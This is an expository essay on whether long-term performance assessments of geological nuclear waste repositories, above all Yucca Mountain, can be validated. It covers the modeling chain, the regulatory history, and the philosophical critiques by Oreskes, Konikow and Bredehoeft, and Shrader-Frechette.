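# Can predictions of long-term nuclear waste repository behavior be validated?

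## What a repository performance assessment predicts, and what it means to validate it

A geological repository is a network of tunnels, usually several hundred metres underground, where a country plans to leave its most radioactive waste permanently. Most of that waste is spent fuel from power reactors, and the rest comes largely from weapons production. Metal containers and shields are the first barriers between the waste and people, followed by the rock, through which water moves slowly. Once operators have filled the tunnels and sealed the shafts, safety no longer depends on anyone guarding or repairing the site.

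For that reason, the argument for safety has to come before closure. A regulator who licenses a reactor can watch it run and order repairs, but a repository that leaks will probably do so long after the body that licensed it has disappeared. As Rechard, Cotton and colleagues point out in *Technical Lessons to Learn in Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, American rules require that operators be able to retrieve waste packages for up to 50 years after disposal begins. That is a very small part of the period at issue.

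The developer's main tool is a performance assessment, which uses linked models to make a quantitative estimate of how well the repository will contain and isolate its waste. The best-documented example is the series of total system performance assessments (TSPAs) that the US Department of Energy made for Yucca Mountain, a ridge of volcanic rock in Nevada. *Total System Performance Assessment for Yucca Mountain* (Swift, 2008) lists four questions for such an assessment to answer: what can happen, how likely it is, what the consequences would be, and how reliable the first three answers are, which is the subject of the dispute over validation.

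The main result is a dose, the amount of radiation that one hypothetical person would receive in a year, measured in millisieverts (mSv). One mSv is roughly what a person at sea level receives each year from natural sources. For Yucca Mountain, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules (2001) define this person as an adult who drinks two litres of water a day from local wells about 18 km from the repository.

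### One radionuclide, from package to well

Technetium-99, a fission product in reactor fuel, is a convenient atom to follow because it dissolves in groundwater, hardly sticks to rock, and takes about 210,000 years to decay by half.

The technetium starts inside a package with an outer wall of Alloy 22, a corrosion-resistant nickel alloy, under a titanium drip shield. In Swift's account of the 2008 assessment, undisturbed packages rarely fail before 100,000 years. Corrosion gradually removes the heat-treated layer from the closure welds, and cracks then form in the stressed metal beneath. By 500,000 years such cracks are common. Technetium can leave through them only by diffusion, the slow drift of dissolved atoms through still water. Holes that let water flow through the package form later, and by one million years an average of 9% of packages have them. Earthquakes can cause the first releases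 to happen earlier. In the model, shaking strong enough to crack the more vulnerable type of package occurs about once in 100,000 years.

A bed of crushed volcanic rock lies under the package. The Department of Energy's main report on the model, *Total System Performance Assessment Model/Analysis for the License Application* (2008), models transport out of the tunnels by calculating the properties of one representative package and scaling them to the number of failed packages in each part of the repository.

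The technetium then has to travel down to the water table. According to *Reactive Transport Modeling of the Yucca Mountain Site, Nevada*, the repository would sit in the middle of an unsaturated zone about 600 m thick, where the rock's pores hold air as well as water. Water seeping down through fractures carries some technetium, and some of this diffuses sideways into nearly still water in the rock's pores. This process, called matrix diffusion, delays the technetium's descent.

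Once radionuclides reach the water table, they move mostly horizontally. Arnold and Kelkar (2008), in *Conceptual Model of Potential Radionuclide Transport in the Saturated Zone*, count the aquifer as a barrier because it delays radionuclides and gives them time to decay. Technetium decays little, however, unless it is delayed by many tens of thousands of years.

Finally the technetium reaches the wells. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the volume of water that dilutes it at 3,000 acre-feet, about 3.7 million cubic metres, to represent the demand of 15 to 25 farms. Analysts divide the radioactivity arriving in a year by that volume to get a concentration. They then multiply the concentration by a conversion factor to get the yearly dose from drinking the water and from eating crops and animal products raised with it.

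### From a concept to a Monte Carlo run

The aquifer leg also shows how such a model comes into being. It begins with a conceptual model, a description of which processes and structures matter. Here the description is that water moves along spaced-out fractures in volcanic rock, that dissolved atoms wander into the pores between them, and that further on the path enters looser sediment. Modelers then turn the description into equations. In its simplest one-dimensional form, the equation for a dissolved radionuclide is

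∂C/∂t = −v ∂C/∂x + D ∂²C/∂x² − λC

where C is the concentration at distance x and time t. The first term on the right carries the radionuclide along at the speed of the water, v; the second spreads it out, at a rate set by D; the third removes what decays, at the rate λ. A realistic model adds terms for matrix diffusion and for sticking to rock. If the real water ran mainly through a fault that the concept left out, the equation would solve just as smoothly.

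Arnold, Hadgu and Sallaberry, in *Sensitivity Analyses of Radionuclide Transport in the Saturated Zone*, describe the next steps. A computer code solves the flow equations on a three-dimensional grid covering 30 by 45 km and tracks particles from beneath the repository to the 18 km boundary. The full assessment does not rerun this model each time. The modelers ran it 200 times in advance for each of 12 groups of radionuclides, with different inputs, and stored the results as "breakthrough curves". Each curve gives the rate at which a steady release under the repository would arrive at the boundary as time passes. The TSPA takes the release that its other submodels have calculated, treats it as a series of small pulses, delays and smears each pulse as the stored curve prescribes, and adds them up. This is quick, and it also means that the full assessment can produce no behaviour of the aquifer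 that those stored runs lack. (A separate one-dimensional model handles chains of decay.)

*Yucca Mountain 2008 Performance Assessment*, by Helton, Hansen and Sallaberry, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance in future events, such as the date and size of an earthquake. The second is ignorance about quantities that have a fixed value, and the 2008 assessment had 392 inputs of this kind. One is a multiplier on the rate of groundwater flow, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.31 and 3.2, a tenfold range. Arnold and colleagues found that this multiplier accounted for more than half of the variation in median travel time for radionuclides that travel only in solution.

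Write a for one possible future and e for one complete set of the uncertain inputs. For each e, the analysts average the dose over all futures, weighted by their probability:

D̄(t | e) = ∫ D(t | a, e) p(a | e) da

The department had to decide which futures to include in that average. Swift reports that it examined 374 features, events and processes and kept 152. The rules required it to leave out anything with less than one chance in 100 million per year. An intrusion of magma into the tunnels has a mean chance of 1.7 in 100 million per year, so it narrowly qualifies, and the modelers assumed that it would ruin every package. Weighting by probability greatly reduces its effect on the average. Over 10,000 years the chance of an intrusion is about 0.00017, so an intrusion that led to a dose of 10 mSv a year (an invented figure) would add only 0.0017 mSv a year to the average.

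A Monte Carlo run, a set of repeated calculations with sampled inputs, deals with e. Hansen, Brooks and colleagues, in *Yucca Mountain 2008 Performance Assessment*, used 300 sets of inputs, chosen by a method that spreads the samples evenly across the range of each one. For each set they added the doses from undisturbed corrosion and from six kinds of disruption, among them early package failures, earthquakes and volcanic events. The mean of the 300 resulting curves is the figure that the 10,000-year limit applies to:

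D̄(t) ≈ (1/300) Σ D̄(t | eᵢ)

Three independent samples of 300 also produced similar curves. This agreement shows that 300 is enough, but it isn't evidence that the model describes the mountain correctly, because three samples from a model with the wrong aquifer would agree equally well.

### Five terms, with examples

Verification means checking that a code solves its equations correctly. In a few of the fastest aquifer runs, technetium arrives in an abrupt jump at year 10, which Arnold and colleagues trace to the code's 10-year time step. Rerunning them with a shorter step would be a way to verify the code, but it would not test whether the model describes the real aquifer in Nevada.

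Calibration means adjusting a model's inputs until its outputs match observations. The same modelers adjusted the permeability of the rock, or how easily water passes through it, until the simulated water levels matched those in wells. Matching water levels alone can be misleading, because doubling both the permeability and the amount of water flowing through leaves the levels unchanged but makes the water move twice as fast. So it helps that the modelers also calibrated to estimated flow rates at the edges of the model.

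Validation means showing that a model represents the real system well enough, and how much this can establish is disputed. A typical attempt at Yucca Mountain compared the unsaturated-zone model's predictions with the results of a field test in Alcove 1, a chamber off the exploratory tunnel. Regulators later preferred the terms "confidence building" and "model support" to "validation".

Confirmation is the support a model gains from agreement with observation, and it is always partial. Arnold and colleagues held back some water-level measurements from the calibration and then compared the model with them. Agreement with those measurements supports the flow model, but it is very weak evidence about the spacing of the fractures that carry water. Water levels hardly reflect that spacing, which accounted for another 12 to 19% of the variation in travel time. Models with different spacings could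 fit the same levels, an example of what hydrologists call nonuniqueness.

A safety case sets out, in an organized way, the reasons and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system will be safe enough. For example, part of a repository's safety case might be that few waste packages will crack in the first 10,000 years, which corrosion tests and earthquake records support, and that if more crack than expected, technetium will still escape slowly enough to keep the dose low. The performance assessment supplies the numbers, and the safety case must also give reasons for trusting them.

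### The Yucca Mountain limits and chronology

Congress directed the Department of Energy to concentrate on Yucca Mountain in 1987. The site studies that followed used roughly 8 miles of test tunnels and 450 boreholes, according to the contractor's figures cited in OKDIARIO's *America built a nuclear tomb under the Nevada desert*. In 2002 the Secretary of Energy and then the President recommended the site, and Congress approved it over Nevada's objection.

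By then the Environmental Protection Agency had set a limit of 0.15 mSv a year for 10,000 years. In 1995 the National Academy of Sciences had advised assessing the time of greatest risk within the period of geologic stability, which is about a million years at this site. Congress had required the agency to follow that advice, and a court ruled that it had not and sent the standard back. The amended standard of October 2008, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2025), keeps the limit of 0.15 mSv a year for the first 10,000 years and adds a limit of 1 mSv a year after that, until the end of geologic stability.

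The department had submitted its license application in June 2008, when the limit for the later period was still a proposal. According to Swift, the highest mean doses in the application were 0.0024 mSv a year within 10,000 years and 0.02 mSv a year within a million years, about one-sixtieth and one-fiftieth of the final limits.

No licensing decision followed. The Obama administration ended the project in 2010, and attempts to revive it between 2017 and 2019 failed, according to American Journal News' *O’Donnell says storing nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain is a “complicated question”*. The Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, found that the department had cited no technical or safety problem when it moved to end the project. The licensing board suspended its hearing in 2011. As of 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *America’s Nuclear Waste Impasse*,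 federal law still designates the site and the application remains on file, but nobody has authorized construction.

The government is now considering sites other than Yucca Mountain. In July 2026 the department announced preliminary agreements with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho on campuses that could handle nuclear fuel through to final disposition. Nevada's senators then reintroduced a bill to repeal Yucca Mountain's designation and revoke the licensing proceeding, according to the Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository ‘remains dead’*. More than 95,000 metric tons of waste have accumulated around the country, according to *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage* (Patteson, 2026).

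### A forecast that nobody can check

The usual way to test a predictive model is to wait and compare its predictions with what happens, as weather forecasters do every day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Perspectives on Model Validation in High-Level Radioactive Waste Management Programs* (1999), a paper by staff of the American and Swedish regulators, acknowledges that nobody can test repository models this way over the distances and times they cover. It adds that data on a site are few and imprecise, so when a model and a measurement disagree, it is hard to tell whether the model or its inputs are wrong.

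Monitoring would be of limited help in validating the assessment. If undisturbed packages rarely fail before 100,000 years, instruments in the tunnels should detect no leak in a century, but they would most likely detect none even if the true figure were 5,000 years. Even an observer at the end of the million years would have seen only one future, whereas the regulated quantity is an average over all possible futures.

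Forecasts for the same repository can therefore disagree without either being ruled out. In 2005 the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, estimated that the highest dose within a million years would be 0.0002 mSv a year, a hundredth of the department's later figure. Swift attributes the gap to different assumptions, including how much water seeps into the tunnels and how readily plutonium dissolves, and notes that the institute's model left out earthquakes and volcanic events. Both results fall below the limit, and no one will ever measure the actual dose to find out which is closer.

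Only parts of the repository model can be tested, for example by measuring corrosion in laboratory samples, releasing water into a few metres of rock, or monitoring water levels in a well. The disagreement is over whether such tests can ever justify calling the model of the whole repository valid, even for the limited purpose of a licensing decision.

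## The argument that models of open natural systems cannot be validated

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) made the best-known case that such predictions cannot be validated in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, published in *Science*. Oreskes and Belitz worked in earth sciences at Dartmouth College, and Shrader-Frechette is a philosopher. The three argue that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. Observations can only partly confirm such a model, and its predictions always stay open to question. They had noticed that claims of validation were especially common where a public decision was at stake, and they name Yucca Mountain as the leading example.

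The paper makes two claims that a reader can accept or reject separately. One is a logical claim about what evidence can establish. The other is that the words "verified" and "validated" mislead the people who rely on models.

### Closed and open systems

To verify a statement, in the ordinary sense, is to show that it is true. Oreskes and colleagues hold that this is possible only in a closed system, where nothing outside the stated terms can affect the result. Arithmetic is closed because people fix the meaning of its symbols. Their example of an open system is an author who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but he is not home because his mother has died. He had meant what he said, but his statement depended on an unstated condition that nothing more important would come up. A strict logician might call the statement false as worded, though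 nobody could have listed all such conditions beforehand.

Some parts of a groundwater code are closed, and programmers can test them by comparing the code's output with the exact solution to a problem. Many modelers call this check verification. Oreskes and colleagues prefer "benchmarking", because agreement between two calculations isn't evidence about the rock. The check also can't cover the cases that matter, because people write numerical codes for problems that have no exact solution.

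Once modelers apply the code to a real place, the system is open, partly because they never have all the inputs. A regional model needs permeability and porosity (the fraction of the rock that is pore space) values for every grid cell, but measurements exist for only a few boreholes. Measuring the whole region would require mining it out, and even closely spaced drilling could change how the water flows.

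Scale is a further difficulty because small-scale permeability measurements cannot simply be added up to give the permeability of a larger volume. A model's grid cell may be tens of metres or kilometres across, while most tests sample a much smaller volume. A block of tight rock with one open fracture can carry far more water than expected from any core sample taken from it. The flow equations also treat rock as a continuous medium, so they give an average velocity and leave out movement through individual pores.

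Measurements depend on assumptions. Geochemists often assume that the minerals in a rock have reached equilibrium with the surrounding water because they lack data on reaction rates, although many rocks show signs of disequilibrium. Sometimes the data are less reliable than the model they are used to test. Bokulich and Oreskes (2017), in *Models in the Geosciences*, recall a congressional hearing at which satellite and balloon records seemed to contradict climate models on greenhouse warming. The models later proved more reliable than the records.

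In a later essay, *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, Oreskes sorts these gaps by whether they enter through the choice of what to include, the equations, or the input values. She adds that an open model need not be bad. The odds in a card game look like a closed calculation, but they hold only if the dealer is honest.

### When a prediction fails, and when it succeeds

A model needs additional assumptions before it can predict anything, which philosophers call auxiliary hypotheses. If the prediction fails, the main idea or any of these assumptions may be wrong. Oreskes gives the example of Copernicus, whose theory implied that the stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves round the sun. Astronomers looked for this shift and didn't see it, and many rejected the theory. The theory was right about the Earth's motion, but the astronomers had wrongly assumed that the stars were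 close enough, and their instruments good enough, for them to see the shift.

Oreskes and colleagues argue that nonuniqueness makes a successful prediction even harder to interpret. When two models fit the observations equally well, modelers cannot use those observations to choose between them, so they rely on simplicity, elegance, or personal and political preferences.

### An aquifer with the same water levels and a different travel time

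Groundwater modelers usually know the water levels best and the properties of the rock least. A deliberately simple aquifer shows how much the assumed rock properties can vary and still fit the known water levels.

Take a layer of rock of thickness b. Rain soaks into it evenly at a rate R, called the recharge. No water crosses the divide at x = 0, and all of it leaves at x = L. In a steady state, the water passing any point x must equal everything that has soaked in between the divide and that point, which is Rx for each metre of width. Darcy's law, the standard rule for slow flow through rock, sets this flow equal to the slope of the water level h multiplied by the transmissivity T, a measure of how easily the whole thickness of the layer passes water:

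Rx = −T dh/dx

Integrating from x to L gives the water level everywhere:

h(x) = h(L) + (R/2T)(L² − x²)

R and T appear only as a ratio, so someone with water levels alone can find R/T but not R or T separately.

The travel time depends on something else. Water occupies only the fraction n of the rock that is pore space, so it moves at a speed v = Rx/(bn), and the time it takes from a starting point x₀ to the outlet is

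t = ∫ dx/v = (bn/R) ln(L/x₀)

Here R stands without T. Suppose that b is 100 m, x₀ is 500 m and L is 5,000 m, and consider three aquifers with invented properties:

| | Aquifer A | Aquifer B | Aquifer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge R (mm a year) | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Transmissivity T (m² a year) | 500 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Porosity n | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Water level halfway along, above the outlet (m) | 18.75 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
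| Outflow per metre of width (m³ a year) | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Travel time (years) | about 23,000 | about 2,300 | about 2,300 |

A and B have identical water levels in every possible well. If waste lay at x₀ and the regulatory period were 10,000 years, in A a contaminant moving with the water would reach the outlet long after the period ended, but in B it would arrive well before then.

The example also shows how errors can cancel. If the real aquifer is B and a modeler underestimates both recharge and transmissivity tenfold, the simulated water levels will be correct, but the predicted travel time will be ten times too long. Oreskes and colleagues point out that there is often no way to know that errors have canceled.

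Measuring the outflow would distinguish A from B but not A from C, since porosity affects neither the water levels nor the outflow. Dating the water might distinguish A from C, although estimating its age requires further assumptions. New kinds of measurement can therefore reduce nonuniqueness by eliminating some of the rival models. In practice, though, the available measurements may fail to constrain the quantity on which safety depends, as water levels do here.

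### From fitting the past to predicting the future

Suppose the visitor now finds the author at home, working on his paper, and concludes that it is raining. This doesn't follow, because the author might also have stayed home on a fine day. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Oreskes and colleagues argue that people make the same mistake when they reason that if a model is right, the water levels will match, and that because the levels match, the model is right. Laboratory tests, field tests and studies of natural analogues (old natural systems that resemble some part of a repository) all support models by showing that predictions match observations, so none of them can prove a model right.

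Successful tests can still confirm a model, however. Oreskes and colleagues accept that the more numerous and varied the successful tests, the more probable it is that the underlying concept is sound, and they emphasize variety. Modelers at Sandia National Laboratories had argued that tests under conditions irrelevant to regulatory compliance waste resources and can lead people to reject adequate models needlessly. The reply is that success in unfamiliar conditions supports the concept in a way that repeating similar tests cannot, and failure there shows where the model stops working.

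Calibration weakens the support that a good fit gives a model. Some hydrologists divide their data in two, adjust the model to fit the first part, and then compare it with the second, which they call verification. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the second comparison usually goes badly and the modelers adjust the inputs again, so the test becomes more calibration. Oreskes and colleagues say that a model retuned in this way has only "forced empirical adequacy". The term comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that science should aim at "empirical adequacy", or agreement with what people can observe, because truth is out of reach. On this reasoning, the water levels that the Yucca Mountain modelers held back count as a test only if nobody adjusted the model after seeing the result.

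Even a genuine fit covers only the period of the observations, and an error too small to notice in that period may grow later. As a hypothetical example, suppose a slow process raises the permeability of a rock by 0.01% a year and the model leaves it out. After 30 years of monitoring, the error is 0.3%, far too little to notice. After 10,000 years, the true permeability is 2.7 times the modeled one. The system itself may also change. Oreskes and colleagues consider geological changes at a repository site almost certain, given enough time. They also cite comparisons of old forecasts with what later happened (post-audits), in which models that had fit past data well made poor predictions.

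### How much the logic proves

Oreskes and colleagues acknowledge that the argument from affirming the consequent rules out verifying any scientific hypothesis. It therefore applies to predicting an eclipse as much as to predicting a radiation dose in Nevada, yet nobody hesitates to rely on eclipse tables. If repository models deserve special doubt, the reasons must come from the other premises, such as sparse inputs, heavy calibration and long extrapolation. These are matters of degree, and modelers can address some of them.

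Oreskes provides much of the support for that narrower argument by examining where scientists have predicted successfully. Astronomers predict eclipses from a few measurable quantities that hardly change, and the planets repeatedly return to the same positions. Weather forecasters face a far messier system, but the US National Weather Service issues about 10 million forecasts a year, and forecasters have corrected their models after many failures. Repository modelers lack both simple, well-measured inputs and repeated trials, because a repository's inputs are many and poorly measured and it will run only once.

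She argues that adding detail does not solve the problem. Each added process makes the model more realistic but also brings inputs that somebody must measure or guess, which makes it harder to tell whether a test of the whole model means anything. She calls this the complexity paradox. She concedes that extra variables can help. O'Neill's 1973 study of ecological models found that bias from individual variables fell as the number of variables grew, while the uncertainties in their values accumulated. The 2008 Yucca Mountain assessment, with its 392 uncertain inputs, is the sort of model the paradox describes. The paradox implies that a simpler model would have been easier to test, but not that it would have been more accurate.

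Oreskes (1998), in *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models*, concludes that nobody can demonstrate the predictive reliability of a model of a complex natural system before using it. This wording fits the evidence better than the unqualified 1994 claim that validation is "impossible". She uses Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy to warn about relying on track records. For decades it predicted the planets better than Copernicus's system did, and Oreskes remarks that if there had been computers, its users could fairly have called it validated. However, people who wanted only to know where a planet would appear next month were right to trust Ptolemy. They would have gone wrong by relying on his picture for something he had not tested, such as the distance to the stars. A repository forecast is also an extrapolation to something untested.

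### Konikow and Bredehoeft on falsification

Two years before the *Science* paper, the groundwater hydrologists Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992) reached a similar conclusion in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*. They treat a model as a scientific hypothesis and follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that a failed prediction can refute a theory but no number of successful ones can prove it. They conclude that scientists can test and invalidate a groundwater model but never validate it. Testing is still worthwhile, they add, because studying errors leads to better models. They also use case histories of three sites to show that calibration gives no unique answer.

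Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993), in the short editorial *Ground-water models*, note that Popper's view is one opinion among several, though they and many other scientists share it. The French hydrologist Ghislain de Marsily and his colleagues objected that it was excessive to invoke Popper against models built on mass balance and Darcy's law, as Andréassian (2023) recounts in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*.

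Popper's contrast is less sharp in practice than the phrase "only invalidated" suggests. A failed prediction may be the fault of an auxiliary hypothesis or of the data, so it does not by itself prove a model false. Oreskes and colleagues accept this. They agree with Popper that a theory can in principle be proved false but cannot be proved true, but they observe that scientists routinely modify a model to save it, and that philosophers still dispute when the modifications should stop. They also say that they have never seen a paper whose authors reported that the data had invalidated their model.

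*Towards a methodology for testing models as hypotheses in the inexact sciences* cites studies that rejected every model they tried, even after allowing for errors in the data. It argues that scientists learn more from rejecting a model and working out why it failed than from accepting the best one available when it is not fit for its purpose. For a repository, the useful part of the Popperian view is perhaps its requirement that modelers say before a test what result would make them give up the model. Otherwise, they can blame any failure on an input and never put the underlying concept at risk.

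### Whether the words mislead

The objection to the language of validation does not depend on Popper. Bredehoeft and Konikow argue that the public hears "validated" as "correct", whatever caveats the modelers attach. Oreskes and colleagues object that "verify" and "validate" are affirmative words that suggest a yes-or-no answer, when agreement with data is nearly always partial, and encourage modelers to report success. In one published plan, the first step of validation was to develop a strategy for demonstrating regulatory compliance.

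The logical argument does not apply to a weaker sense of "validation". A valid contract is one that nothing has nullified, and a valid argument is one without errors of logic. Oreskes and colleagues allow that someone could call a generic computer code valid in this way if it is consistent and has no known flaws. They assert that validation is impossible in the stronger sense, in which a validated model of a site shows how the site really is. Official bodies used the stronger sense. In 1986 the Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world", and the International Atomic Energy Agency had published a similar definition in 1982. The Sandia modelers tried to keep using the word without making that claim. They wrote that models can never be validated and that validation is therefore a process of building confidence, a statement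 that Oreskes and colleagues found almost incomprehensible.

Whether the public is misled is a factual question, and the evidence in the 1994 paper is thin. It consists of dictionary entries, official definitions like these, and Konikow and Bredehoeft's long experience of working with government officials. The paper includes no survey of what readers take the words to mean.

The 1997 Red River flood suggests that banning the word "validated" would not prevent the harm that model predictions can do. Oreskes relates that the National Weather Service issued outlooks that spring for the river at Grand Forks, North Dakota, of a 47.5-foot crest without further precipitation and a 49-foot crest with it. The town prepared for 51 feet, but the river reached 54.11 feet and did between one and two billion dollars of damage. Although the forecasters had added disclaimers, local officials took the two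 numbers as the limits of what could happen. In her account, the harm came from the precise figures, and she does not mention any claim that the model had been validated.

The critics largely accept this. Oreskes writes that the uncertainties in large models will not disappear just because people talk about them differently. The US Geological Survey took the same view when it adopted Konikow and Bredehoeft's vocabulary. USGS's *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993) tells staff to use the terms "model testing", "history matching" or "sensitivity testing" instead. It notes that changing the term does not alter how much confidence a model deserves, though it might remind authors and readers how much is appropriate.

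The critics had considerable influence on vocabulary. The National Research Council found the case against "validation" persuasive in *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) and preferred "evaluation". In 2012, the journal *Ground Water* reprinted Bredehoeft and Konikow's 1993 editorial as one of the ideas that had influenced generations of hydrogeologists, along with their new comments, *Reflections on our Model Validation editorial* (2012). The word "validation" has persisted more outside research. Repository licensing involves engineers, lawyers and scientists, and *Models, validation, and applied geochemistry* observes that the word's usual meaning is common in engineering and seems useful in law, although the review considers that meaning contrary to scientific practice.

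### What the critics still let models do

None of these critics wants to abandon modeling. Oreskes and colleagues say that a model can strengthen a hypothesis that other evidence already supports, expose discrepancies in other models, and answer "what if" questions that show where new measurements would help most. In the invented aquifer, for example, the formula for travel time shows that an investigator should measure recharge and porosity before drilling another well for water levels. They call this use heuristic, meaning that it guides further study. They also allow a modeler to call a fit good, fair or poor, or to say that one model of a site performs better than another, but the modeler must show how closely the model corresponds to the real site and where the correspondence ends.

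Oreskes later distinguished short-term predictions, which test a model because people can compare them with events, from long-range forecasts, which nobody can check in time to learn from. She put the Department of Energy's 10,000-year projections for Yucca Mountain in the second group and said they had very little scientific value. But she acknowledged that they could still be useful, since engineers might change the design, or the government might stop the project, if the projected releases looked too high. She treated this point briefly, but it is important because a forecast can serve that purpose only if its numbers deserve some trust, and the critics don't explain how a regulator should decide how much.

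## Shrader-Frechette's critique of inference at Yucca Mountain

Shrader-Frechette, the philosopher who co-authored the *Science* paper, had published a book a year earlier about the reasoning in the Department of Energy's studies of the site. In *Burying Uncertainty* (1993), she accepts that scientists in every field simplify, extrapolate from samples and rely on judgment. But she argues that the assessors at Yucca Mountain drew firmer conclusions than their evidence allowed, and she quotes the sentences in which they did so. This charge is narrower than the one about models in general, and assessors could answer it by finding better evidence or drawing a more modest conclusion.

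The documents she criticizes date from the 1980s and early 1990s, when the design relied on steel canisters that were supposed to last 300 to 1,000 years. They long predate the 2008 assessment. The main one is the Early Site Suitability Evaluation of 1992, in which a team working for the department judged the site against official siting guidelines. Fourteen peer reviewers commented on it.

### No evidence of harm

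The department wrote that "no mechanisms have been identified" by which expected earthquakes or other movements of the crust could cause unacceptable releases. It concluded that nothing in its review supported "a finding that the site is not likely to meet" the requirement. Shrader-Frechette calls this an appeal to ignorance, the mistake of treating a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it.

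Read literally, the double negative is harmless, since it means only that nobody had shown the site to be unsuitable. The problem was the 1992 team's rule for interpreting such results, which allowed only two verdicts, suitable and unsuitable. If current information did not show that the site was unsuitable, the team recorded at least a "lower-level" finding of suitability, so a complete lack of data would have counted in the site's favor. Shrader-Frechette adds that treating an unrefuted claim as confirmed also affirms the consequent. She wants a third verdict, "uncertain". Several reviewers complained that they had only the two choices, although there was too little "defensible, site-specific information" to accept or reject the site.

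Most of the reviewers nevertheless signed a statement that called the findings "balanced and defensible". Shrader-Frechette discounts their approval because the department's guidelines did not permit a "no decision" finding. But the guidelines also included a higher-level finding, which suggests that the lower-level one was provisional. If the lower-level finding meant only that the department should keep studying the site, the rule did little harm, though it would do real harm if someone later cited the finding as evidence of safety.

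As a deduction, the inference is invalid. As inductive reasoning, it is as strong as the search behind it. Let p be the chance that the site has a serious flaw, and d the chance that a search would find the flaw if it exists. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a flaw becomes

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If a flaw is initially as likely as not, a search with a 90% chance of detecting it (d = 0.9) that finds nothing reduces the probability of a flaw to about 9%, but one with d = 0.1 reduces it only to 47%. Shrader-Frechette accepts the principle, since she allows that an exhaustive search that finds nothing can justify a conclusion. In her best example, d was close to zero for a fast path for water through the mountain. One group of assessors admitted that nobody had measured how much water infiltrates the mountain and that they had left out flow through fractures, but they still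 predicted less than one health effect every 1,400 years. To support that prediction, they would have had to measure infiltration, include fracture flow, and show that their tests would have detected a fast path if there were one.

### Short records and small samples

The department wrote that, judging from the geologic record, it expected no dissolution of the rock in the first 10,000 years after closure "or thereafter". It also wrote that Yucca Mountain would meet the federal standards if present conditions persisted for 10,000 years. Shrader-Frechette treats both statements as unjustified assumptions that the future will be like the past. Her objection to the second is weak, because the statement is conditional, and she recommends "if … then" claims to assessors who cannot vouch for their assumptions.

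Her evidence about the length of the records is stronger. Rainfall data for the site went back about 30 years. Many experiments lasted 6, 11 or 18 months, and researchers described one 304-day experiment as "long-term". In some year-long tests at 200 °C, the temperature expected next to the waste, every canister made of the planned material cracked.

An analyst who has seen no storm of a certain kind in a 30-year record can rule out, with 95% confidence, only that such storms come more often than about once in ten years. If the yearly probability of such a storm is q, the chance of seeing none in 30 years is (1 − q)³⁰, which is 5% when q is about 0.095.

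Geologists can also use much older evidence in the rocks and sediments. In 1992 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that a doubling of rainfall would raise the water table by at most 400 feet, which would leave the repository above it. Shrader-Frechette replies that the same panel acknowledged large uncertainty and relied heavily on expert judgment. The inference from past to future is therefore weak rather than invalid, and how weak depends on the prediction. A long geological record and an understanding of what drives the changes can strengthen the inference for climate. A newly chosen canister metal has no such record, so engineers would need longer tests and a good account of how it corrodes.

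Shrader-Frechette bases the claim that nobody can make such predictions on K. V. Hodges, an MIT geologist and one of the fourteen reviewers. He called it "patently absurd" to try to predict the probability of volcanic disruption over 10,000 years. In *Risk Estimation and Expert Judgment* (1992), she writes that the whole group confirmed his view, but their joint statement is milder. It warns of substantial uncertainties "that cannot be quantified using standard statistical methods". She also wrongly calls an event with a yearly probability of one in a million "virtually certain" during the repository's lifetime. Its probability is only 0.1% over 1,000 years and 1% over 10,000.

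It is hard to know whether small samples represent the rest of the rock. The department judged that measurements of how easily water passes through the rock in the southeast of the area were "representative of the values along the flow path". Yet this property varied by eight orders of magnitude in the mountain's tuff, a rock formed from volcanic ash. As late as 1988, only one borehole had reached the rock beneath the tuff.

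Shrader-Frechette compares describing the site from a few dozen boreholes to describing a large library from a few dozen books. Books picked at random would reveal a good deal about the typical book but very little about the rare ones. In fractured rock the rare features matter most, because a single open fracture may carry much of the water. If a borehole would hit a fast path at 5% of the possible drilling locations, the chance that 29 randomly placed holes would all miss is 0.95²⁹, or about 23%. At 1% of locations, the chance is about 75%. Drilling more holes would help, but she points out that it can also damage the site. The department later dug miles of tunnels, where researchers could look for fast paths directly, for instance by checking for chlorine-36 from nuclear weapons tests.

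Some laboratory samples were also biased. Hydrogeologists used crushed rock to measure how strongly the tuff retains radionuclides, but intact, fractured rock probably retains them less strongly. More tests on crushed rock would repeat the error, so the remedy is to test intact rock underground.

Her example is Maxey Flats, a site for low-level waste in Kentucky that opened in 1962. A geologist studied wells there for ten days, found them dry, and concluded that water could hardly move through the ground. Other investigators later watched the wells for a year and saw some of them fill. The operators had said that plutonium would take 24,000 years to travel half an inch, but it was two miles away within ten years. She acknowledges that Maxey Flats had heavy rain, shallow trenches and no canisters. The site therefore can't be used to estimate how fast waste would travel in Nevada, but it does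 show how dry wells can mislead people about fractured rock.

She goes much further when she supposes that the estimates for Yucca Mountain might be wrong by six orders of magnitude, as some other risk estimates have been. The repository might then cause 100 million to 1 billion fatal cancers a year. Psychologists have found experts to be overconfident, which gives her a general reason to expect optimistic errors, but she identifies nothing at Yucca Mountain that would produce an error of that size.

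### Judgment in place of measurement

The department's researchers described their early estimates of groundwater flow, chemistry and canister life as "realistic" rather than conservative, and said they had to "rely heavily on professional judgment" because data were limited. The department defended this approach by saying the evidence had produced "considerable, if not complete, confidence in the minds of responsible investigators". Shrader-Frechette objects that this appeal to authority provides no empirical evidence.

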